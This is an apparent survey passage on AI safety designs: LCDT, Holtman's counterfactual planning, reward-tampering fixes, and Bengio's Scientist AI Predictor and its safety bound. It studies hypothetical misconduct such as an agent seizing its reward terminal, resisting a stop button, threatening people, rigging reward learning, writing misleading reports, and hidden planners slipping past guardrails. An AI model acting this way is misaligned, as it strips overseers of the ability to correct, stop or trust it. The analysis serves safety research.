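The agent's altered model can be inconsistent. In an example from critics of the theory, an LCDT agent can burn a person's kite. It correctly predicts that the kite would then be gone, but it must keep its earlier estimate of what the person will do, including a large chance that they will fly the kite. The model still produces a score for each action, but the score may be meaningless.

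The agent also reasons badly about plans that involve anyone else. It has no reason to ask a person to open a door, because it assumes the request won't change what the person does. It likewise assumes it can't influence its own later choices, so it will start building a factory only if it already expects its future self to finish the job. Its ability to plan therefore depends on an assumption that the theory doesn't specify. It might delete itself to free disk space, since it assumes its future decisions will be the same either way.

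Proponents reply that LCDT suits some tasks better than others. A system can imitate a careful adviser, for example, by predicting what the adviser would do, without influencing anyone. If the adviser would choose option B three times out of four, the system matches the adviser most often by choosing B, and LCDT has no causal link to cut. But a detailed simulation of a person may contain something that counts as an agent. The system would then misjudge how changes to its simulation affect the result.

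This also depends on recognising agents. The agent can mark the approval as a decision if its model represents the manager as a single person, but if the model represents the manager as billions of brain cells, it may find no agent to mark and is then free to look for inputs that make the cells produce an approval. Even with correct labels, it can bypass people's decisions, for example by leaving someone's choice between two buttons alone but swapping the wires behind them.

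### A restriction on aims or a mistake about the world

The cut can specify what the agent is trying to do rather than what it believes, which is a good answer to the objection that LCDT rests on a falsehood. A judge may know that a piece of evidence is true and still disregard it because the police obtained it illegally. In the same way, the agent can know that misleading reports win approval and leave that fact out when comparing reports. Further evidence would not change this aim, though it would correct a false belief.

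Critics doubt that an agent can keep the model it learns with separate from the one it uses to make decisions. They argue that a learner capable of building a causal model would find the missing arrow in its data, because approvals do follow misleading reports. Proponents answer that the agent keeps the arrow in the model it learns with and removes it only from a copy made for each decision. If the agent later finds that misleading reports win approval 95% of the time, the fixed probability in step 3 rises from 60% to 62.5%, but the misleading report still scores 1 point less than the honest one.

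This answer is convincing for a program that follows the four steps, but less so for a neural network that is supposed to learn them. If the trainers reward the system for real approvals, the misleading report earns 8 points on average and the honest one 3, so training favours networks that use the link. Nobody knows how to ensure that training produces an LCDT agent.

The reward in training would have to leave out the link too, as it does in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. There the designers use a causal model to simulate both an action and a default action, and reward only the difference the action makes through permitted paths. They have to draw the model correctly, including the arrows they want to exclude from the reward.

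### Planning in a deliberately altered world

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) generalises the separation between learning and choosing. The agent learns about the real world, which Holtman calls the learning world. At each step, it builds a planning world from what it has learned, with changes its designers chose. It then finds the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real one.

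In one design, people can send the agent a new reward function through an input terminal. Suppose the agent gets one point for each paperclip and can either make 10 paperclips or take over the terminal and enter a function that gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points per step.

| Action now | Reward now | Next reward, accurate planning | Next reward, altered planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10 | at most 10 | same for both actions |
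| Take over the terminal | 0 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | same for both actions |

An agent that plans with an accurate model takes over the terminal through which people send its reward function, and would fight them for it even with a 1% chance of winning. In the altered planning world, today's reward function also applies to all later steps, so nothing sent through the terminal can change the reward. The agent therefore makes paperclips instead of trying to control the terminal. When people do send a new function, the agent uses it to build the next planning world.

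Holtman's stop button works the same way. The real button stops the agent, but in the planning world the agent carries on after someone presses it.

Holtman argues that even an agent intelligent enough to recognize this would not protect its real ability to earn reward, because only the agent in the planning world has the reward function. The real system carries out the action that the planning calculation selects. Better learning makes the planning world more accurate except where its designers changed it. So the system can learn all about the button without gaining a reason to guard it, as long as nothing replaces the planning procedure.

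Indirect reasons remain, however. An agent might plan to threaten people into helping it make paperclips, and the threat might work better if it first blocked their access to the button. It might also build a second agent to help with production, and Holtman points out that this subagent is unlikely to have its own stop button. The alteration can also cause new problems. In Holtman's earlier simulations, people in the planning world attacked the agent because their terminal didn't work, and this affected the agent's behaviour in the real world.

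Holtman notes that a predictor can fit every past observation without using the agent's action, for example by looking up what followed each situation. A planner that relied on such a predictor would treat all actions as equally good, so it would accidentally plan as if it had no influence over anything. A preference for simpler predictors usually prevents this, especially if the agent has sometimes acted at random.

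Holtman also describes a counterfactual oracle that shows its answer to real people but a blank screen to people in the planning world. It needs no real erasures, but without them it must predict how people react to a blank screen without ever observing that reaction. Holtman suggests that the oracle might instead learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them equally little about the current one.

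### Treating the true reward as a fact

Some agents learn what people want while acting on it, so they may be able to influence what they learn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Succeeding as a banker is easier, with a reward of 10 instead of 1 for a doctor. Whether the child can exploit this by choosing which parent to ask depends on what each parent would say.

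| What the parents would say | Type of learning |
|---|---|
| The mother says banker, the father says doctor | riggable |
| Each answer is equally likely, independently for each parent | unriggable but influenceable |
| Both give the same answer, which the child doesn't know | uninfluenceable |

In the first case, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. Learning is unriggable if no policy changes the expected reward function. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent's actions can reveal but not change.

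Another example from Armstrong and colleagues shows that unriggable learning is not enough. A coin decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent normally receives a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. A white win and a black win are still equally likely to be the rewarded outcome, so the agent has no effect on the average. But after reversing the rule, it only has to lose, which is much easier. As in the parity example, the agent's action and a coin together determine the result.

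*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to make learning uninfluenceable. In one, direct learning, the agent treats what people truly want as a fixed fact and what they tell it as evidence. Suppose the child initially considers both careers equally likely to be right, and an honest parent gives the right answer 90% of the time. Hearing "banker" then raises the probability of banker to 90%. If the child has paid the parent to say it, the answer is not evidence and the probability stays at 50%. The child therefore has nothing to gain from paying, even if it knows that payment changes what parents say.

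Here the agent is right to assume that it can't change the true reward, because the designers have defined the reward as outside its control. But the agent never observes that reward, so it can't learn from experience how reliable each kind of evidence is, and the designers have to specify this. If they fail to allow for payments, the child may treat a paid answer as honest and become 90% sure of it. The opposite mistake could lead an agent to dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Everitt and colleagues also warn that an agent that wants better evidence might question people by force.

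The second method uses the reward function that people would have given the agent if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. In one example, an agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its initial settings reward rocks, but the user wants diamonds and will correct the settings if the agent comes near. An ordinary agent changes the settings so that it gets rewarded for both, then collects both. An agent using the second method gains nothing by changing the actual settings. Once it has learned how the user makes corrections, it works out that the user would have asked for diamonds and collects only those.

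This method avoids having to specify how reliable people's statements are, because the agent can learn how people respond to its behaviour. However, the agent may ignore a real correction that people would not have made under the harmless policy, such as one prompted by damage it would not have done had it stood still. Everitt and colleagues suggest also making the agent plan as if its way of learning the reward will never change, much as Holtman's agent ignores future signals from its terminal. The agent would then have no reason to stop people from switching it to a simpler rule, under which it follows the reward function they gave it most recently.

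## A predictor that may know its influence but is not selected for it

Counterfactual oracles and Holtman's planners work out their answers for an altered world, in which nobody reads the forecast or the stop button has no effect. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who directs research at the non-profit LawZero, has proposed a predictor that can reason about the real world, including the effects of its own answers. Its training is supposed to make it safe by never favouring a model because of those effects.

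Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, named the system Scientist AI because it should explain the world as an ideal scientist would, without pursuing goals in it. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, they suggested that it could predict an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, instead allowed Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, to forecast the effects of its own answers, and offered a formal argument that this is safe.

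### What the Predictor learns

The Predictor receives a statement y and some context x, and returns a probability Q(y | x). Training pushes this towards the Bayesian posterior

P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n),

where P₀ is a broad prior over causal explanations, such as one that favours short ones, and D_n is a fixed dataset of n records. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers approximate this posterior and do not depend on what they would bring about. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor.

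Each record is labeled as either a factual observation or a "communication act". Measurements, program outputs and proofs count as factual observations. Almost everything else is a communication act, which records that a particular source made a claim at a particular time. In an example from Lu and Bengio (2026, *AI Safety*), a company states that its product is safe. The dataset records the statement as an event and leaves the product's safety as an unknown for the Predictor to estimate.

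Suppose half of such products are safe, and companies claim safety for 95% of the safe ones and 80% of the unsafe ones. A company's claim raises the probability that its product is safe from 50% to only 54%. A model that imitates text would mainly learn that companies call their products safe.

A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes hidden facts that could account for a record. When the record is a claim, one of these facts must be whether the claim is true, so the Predictor has to assign a probability to its truth even in subjects where the data contain only claims. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the verified facts are needed mainly to teach the model a format for statements about reality. People can then use the same format to ask about politics or psychology. This assumes that the format keeps its meaning in those subjects, which experiments would have to check.

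An ordinary program, the scaffold, asks the Predictor questions and decides which answers to release. It also uses the Predictor as a guardrail by asking how much an answer would raise the risk of a specified harm compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a set limit, the scaffold withholds the answer.

### What training must leave out

The central requirement is consequence-invariant training. The training objective, the rule for updating the model and the rule for choosing among its saved versions (checkpoints) must contain no signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. This applies to consequences that developers observe, predict or merely want. It forbids:

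- reinforcement learning that rewards answers for their effects on people or events;
- choosing among checkpoints by errors measured after deployment;
- scoring a predictor on the effects that a simulation expects its answers to have;
- feeding the results of a predictor's answers back into the training run that produced it.

Training may still include questions about consequences, such as whether a drug will cause an injury or what will happen if the system publishes a certain forecast. The Predictor loses points if its answers differ from the posterior, but not if the injury occurs.

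The ban on measuring errors after deployment is meant to keep developers, who want accuracy, from selecting a predictor for its influence. A lender that compares models by their errors on real customers may keep one that makes those customers easier to predict. On a fixed dataset, no model gains from its influence, because its predictions can't change the data.

Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement formally, as a symmetry condition. Whenever a relabelling of future events leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike.

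In their example, a marker moves one step left or right each turn. The chance that it moves right equals the published forecast of that chance, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. A predictor could steer the marker to position 3 by forecasting 75% when the marker is left of 3 and 25% when it is right of 3. These forecasts would all be accurate, so accuracy alone does not rule out steering.

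Exchanging left and right turns this predictor into one that steers to −3, and consequence-invariant training cannot favour either one. The posterior must be unchanged by the exchange, so it cannot steer to 3. This symmetry does not rule out steering to 0, because the exchange leaves 0 in place.

The exchange of left and right would also allow training to favour both steering predictors over one that always forecasts 50%, for example by rewarding predictable steps. The requirement in words forbids this preference. Other symmetries may forbid it too, but Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how many useful symmetries exist. They acknowledge that the formal condition is hard to test from a model's behaviour, and leave its exact relation to the requirement in words for later work.

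### Knowledge without a reward for using it

In the parity example, an agent that discovers its influence can use it at once, because it already has an incentive to do so. The Predictor may discover that a forecast of $105 will push a share price to $105, and can say so if asked. Its training gives it no more credit for a forecast that moves the price than for one that does not, so the discovery does not remove the safeguard. The designers also do not need to hide the Predictor's existence from it.

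Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier work on oracles assumed developers would train them by reinforcement learning to make good predictions indefinitely. Such an oracle might lie now to improve its later score, either by obtaining more computing power or by making the world simpler. A predictor fitted only to past data has no later score to improve.

However, the safeguard depends on the whole training process. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, small learners ignored their influence until population-based training added an outer loop that selected among them. A developer would have to keep the Predictor out of every such loop.

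### When two forecasts would both come true

Even a predictor with no stake in the outcome must sometimes give an answer that affects it. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. If the published chance of failure is below 50%, depositors feel reassured and the real chance drops to 5%. If the published chance is 50% or more, they withdraw their money and the real chance rises to 95%.

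| Published chance of failure | Real chance after publication |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 60% | 95% |
| 95% | 95% |

Both 5% and 95% are consistent forecasts, meaning that they remain correct after people read them. Both have an average squared error of 0.0475. A counterfactual oracle would answer 10%, which is correct only if nobody reads it.

The design separates predicting the effect of a forecast from choosing which forecast to publish. For each possible forecast q, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely the bank is to fail if the system publishes q. Each question has a single correct answer. The scaffold then looks for a forecast that satisfies

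q = Q(failure | context, do(publish q)),

where "do" marks an intervention.

Since 5% and 95% both qualify, the scaffold needs another rule to choose between them, and Bengio and colleagues require that rule to be explicit and open to audit. For example, they allow the scaffold to choose the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm, so if the harm is a bank failure, it publishes 5%. The guardrail would also block 95%, because publishing it would change the odds of failure from 9 to 1 against to 19 to 1 in favour.

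The designers use this rule to steer the outcome deliberately. They choose the direction, not the Predictor, and anyone who can inspect the scaffold can see their choice. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Scientist AI* that the rule could instead ignore consequences, for example by picking the forecast that "commits the least about the future". If that means the forecast closest to 50%, this alternative gives no way to choose between 5% and 95%. If the consistent forecasts were 5% and 90%, the Predictor would publish 90%, which is closer to 50%, and probably ruin the bank. An explicit preference for less harm seems better here.

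A rule to prefer less harm is not useful when people disagree about what harm is. In the interview, Bengio gives the example of an election in which voters back whichever candidate a trusted AI predicts will win. A forecast that either candidate will win would come true, and there is no neutral measure of harm for choosing between them. The 2025 proposal would withhold a forecast that would influence an election.

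Sometimes no forecast is consistent. Suppose an outbreak has an 80% chance if the published forecast is below 50%, but a forecast of 50% or more makes people take precautions, which reduces the chance to 20%. The closest forecast the scaffold can publish is 50%, which is still 30 points too high. Bengio and colleagues allow it to publish that forecast, but it would be more informative to withhold the number and explain how people's reactions affect the chance of an outbreak.

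All of this depends on answering the "what if we published q?" questions correctly, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. If past systems always gave the same forecast in the same circumstances, we cannot use their records to separate the forecast's effect from that of the circumstances. The lender's records had the same problem. Bengio and colleagues propose, as one remedy, creating small, artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. The Predictor would then have to generalise from these situations to banks and elections.

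### The safety bound

If training reached the posterior exactly, the Predictor would have no goals beyond the posterior's answers. The system would then be safe if using the posterior behind the guardrail caused little enough harm. Real training doesn't reach the exact posterior, and the 2026 theorem is about the imperfect predictors it produces along the way.

The designers first name a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. They then compare two cases using log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p):

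```
added risk = log-odds of H if the guarded Predictor answers
           − log-odds of H if it never answers
```

A negative result counts as zero. A predictor is dangerous if its added risk exceeds a limit that the designers choose. A limit of 0.1 lets answering raise the chance of H from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.1 in 1,000. The probabilities come from the posterior, so a danger for which the data contain no evidence does not count.

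The argument then has four steps:

1. Sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures their distance from the posterior.
2. Find the share of dangerous predictors in each band among randomly initialised ones. Call the largest share R_shell.
3. Assume that training multiplies the dangerous share within any band by at most a finite factor, C_bad. Also assume that training never produces a kind of predictor that had no chance of arising at initialisation.
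4. After training, the dangerous share in every band is then at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall share is a weighted average over the bands, so it cannot be larger.

The theorem is therefore

Pr(the predictor at training step t is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell,

and it holds at every step. If one in a trillion predictors is dangerous at initialisation in the worst band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C_bad is a trillion, the bound is 1 and gives no assurance.

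The proof doesn't use consequence-invariance, so the same inequality would hold for reinforcement learning. C_bad could be enormous there, because training may search directly for predictors with certain effects. Consequence-invariance is a reason to expect a small C_bad, since training then has no direct signal toward the dangerous predictors. Those predictors could still share some feature that training favours for another reason, such as a style of reasoning that lowers the loss.

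### How rare are dangerous predictors?

The argument for expecting a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If each mistake has a 1% chance and the mistakes are independent, the chance of making all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

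The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ assumes that the mistakes are independent, though. A guardrail that does not recognise one kind of emotional dependence could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason, and the chance of that might be closer to 1%.

An appendix to the paper estimates how rare dangerous predictors are by treating a predictor's answers as a point in a space with one dimension per query, and its errors as a direction away from the posterior. Suppose there are a million dimensions, harm depends on 100 of them, and a dangerous predictor must have at least 1% of its total squared error in those 100. If the direction is random, the average share is 0.01%, and the appendix's formula gives a chance below 10⁻⁷⁸⁰⁰ of reaching 1%.

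With only 10,000 dimensions, the average share is 1%, and the formula gives no protection. A neural network answers every query with the same weights, so its errors on related queries tend to occur together and may vary in far fewer dimensions than there are queries. The paper acknowledges that the argument weakens if harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss hardly penalises. This is the least certain part of the safety case, because a single learned goal could also produce thousands of coordinated errors.

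Nobody can calculate R_shell or C_bad directly. Bengio and colleagues propose training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. The search could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim even if it found none. Sampling the lowest-loss bands is especially hard, because a randomly initialised network almost never predicts well.

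The guardrail checks one answer at a time, but small risks can accumulate. If 1,000 answers each add 0.01 to the log-odds of H, together they add 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Developers would need to limit the total risk or argue separately that it is acceptable.

### Data and developers that bring the effects back

New datasets will contain the effects of earlier models. If one version of the Predictor publishes a warning and a bank fails, the next version may train on both events. The design permits this, since the new run treats them as ordinary records. All the candidates in that run are scored on the same dataset, so none scores better for having helped to create it.

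This reply addresses the Predictor's incentive to influence the world, but its predictions can still have an influence without that incentive. The lender that kept retraining moved its borrowers' default rate to 20% without being rewarded for it, and successive Predictors could shift the world similarly. The safety case also assumes that nobody has arranged the data so that an honest posterior leads to an outcome they want. An earlier AI system with goals might try to do this. Labelling that system's writing as claims would help, but the 2026 paper does not rule out attacks that affect the whole dataset or the program that assigns the labels.

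Developers can also reintroduce selection themselves. Bengio and colleagues rule out using deployment outcomes to choose future predictors, but companies normally keep products that do well. Even withdrawing a predictor because its forecasts caused an accident is selection based on consequences. In this design, developers should instead tighten the guardrail or add the accident to the next dataset as evidence.

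Occasionally choosing between independent models is a much smaller problem than choosing many times among variants of earlier winners. As a rough calculation, suppose developers train eight predictors independently and keep the one with the best results after deployment. The chance that they keep a dangerous one is at most eight times the chance for a single predictor, because at least one of the eight would have to be dangerous. If they then make eight variants of the winner and repeat this for ten rounds, the factor could reach 8¹⁰, or about a billion. A bound of one in a billion on the chance that a single predictor is dangerous would then give no assurance about the final one.

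### Goals learned from human text

Most of the training data come from people, who have goals and sometimes deceive. A model that imitates them may pick up their drives, including self-preservation. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that training an assistant to please people teaches it to choose outputs for their effects. The Predictor instead treats a threat or plea as something a person said, and tries to explain why they said it.

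A more general objection appears in the discussion of *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The model that best predicts the data may itself plan towards goals, because planning works in more situations than rules of thumb do. Similar worries arose about BoMAI, where a short program might simulate beings that plan. If such a planner formed inside the Predictor, removing rewards for consequences would not necessarily remove it.

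Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner could do serious harm only by giving many false assurances of safety. Its reasons would either appear in the Explainer's statements, where people could inspect them, or leave inconsistencies that training penalises. They concede that the network might hold beliefs it never expresses in language, and for that case they argue that dangerous patterns of error are rare. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio likewise argued that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. Since one planner could coordinate many errors, this reply is only as strong as the evidence that training rarely produces planners.

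### Agents built around the Predictor

A good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A program can use it to estimate how likely each of 1,000 actions is to achieve a goal, then take the one most likely to succeed. Bengio accepted this in the interview and now wants to build such agents, with the goals and safety limits in the scaffold. Lu and Bengio describe an agent that proposes a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt a service or create a new weakness, and the scaffold compares the risks with fixed limits before it installs the patch.

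An agent searching for a good action can also find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful proposal in 10,000, an agent that tries a million harmful proposals will find about 100 that pass. Bengio proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, and rejecting proposals when the guardrail is unsure of its own estimate. He says the same mathematics can then protect the agent, but the 2026 theorem covers only the Predictor. The theorem also doesn't cover people's misuse of honest answers or interactions between several Predictors. Lu and Bengio therefore recommend further controls, including limited permissions, independent checks and monitoring that the agent cannot alter.

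### What exists so far

The 2026 paper contains no experiments. It lists requirements for labelling the data but gives no finished method for meeting them. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that work was under way and that they would test each component at increasing scales.

Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April, reports that LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors, while a full-scale model would cost billions. Critics doubt that the approach will be as sound in practice as in theory, and fear that it will be ready too late to matter.

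Bengio described two kinds of planned experiments to 80,000 Hours. One would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other would fine-tune a larger existing model with the new objective and relabelled data, and measure whether the model becomes less deceptive as training continues. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, but it loses the mathematical guarantee, which requires training to start from a random network.

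In LawZero's early tests, most of the publicly available models did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to those benchmarks. A drop in scores after Scientist AI training would therefore not show that the new objective had made a model less capable.
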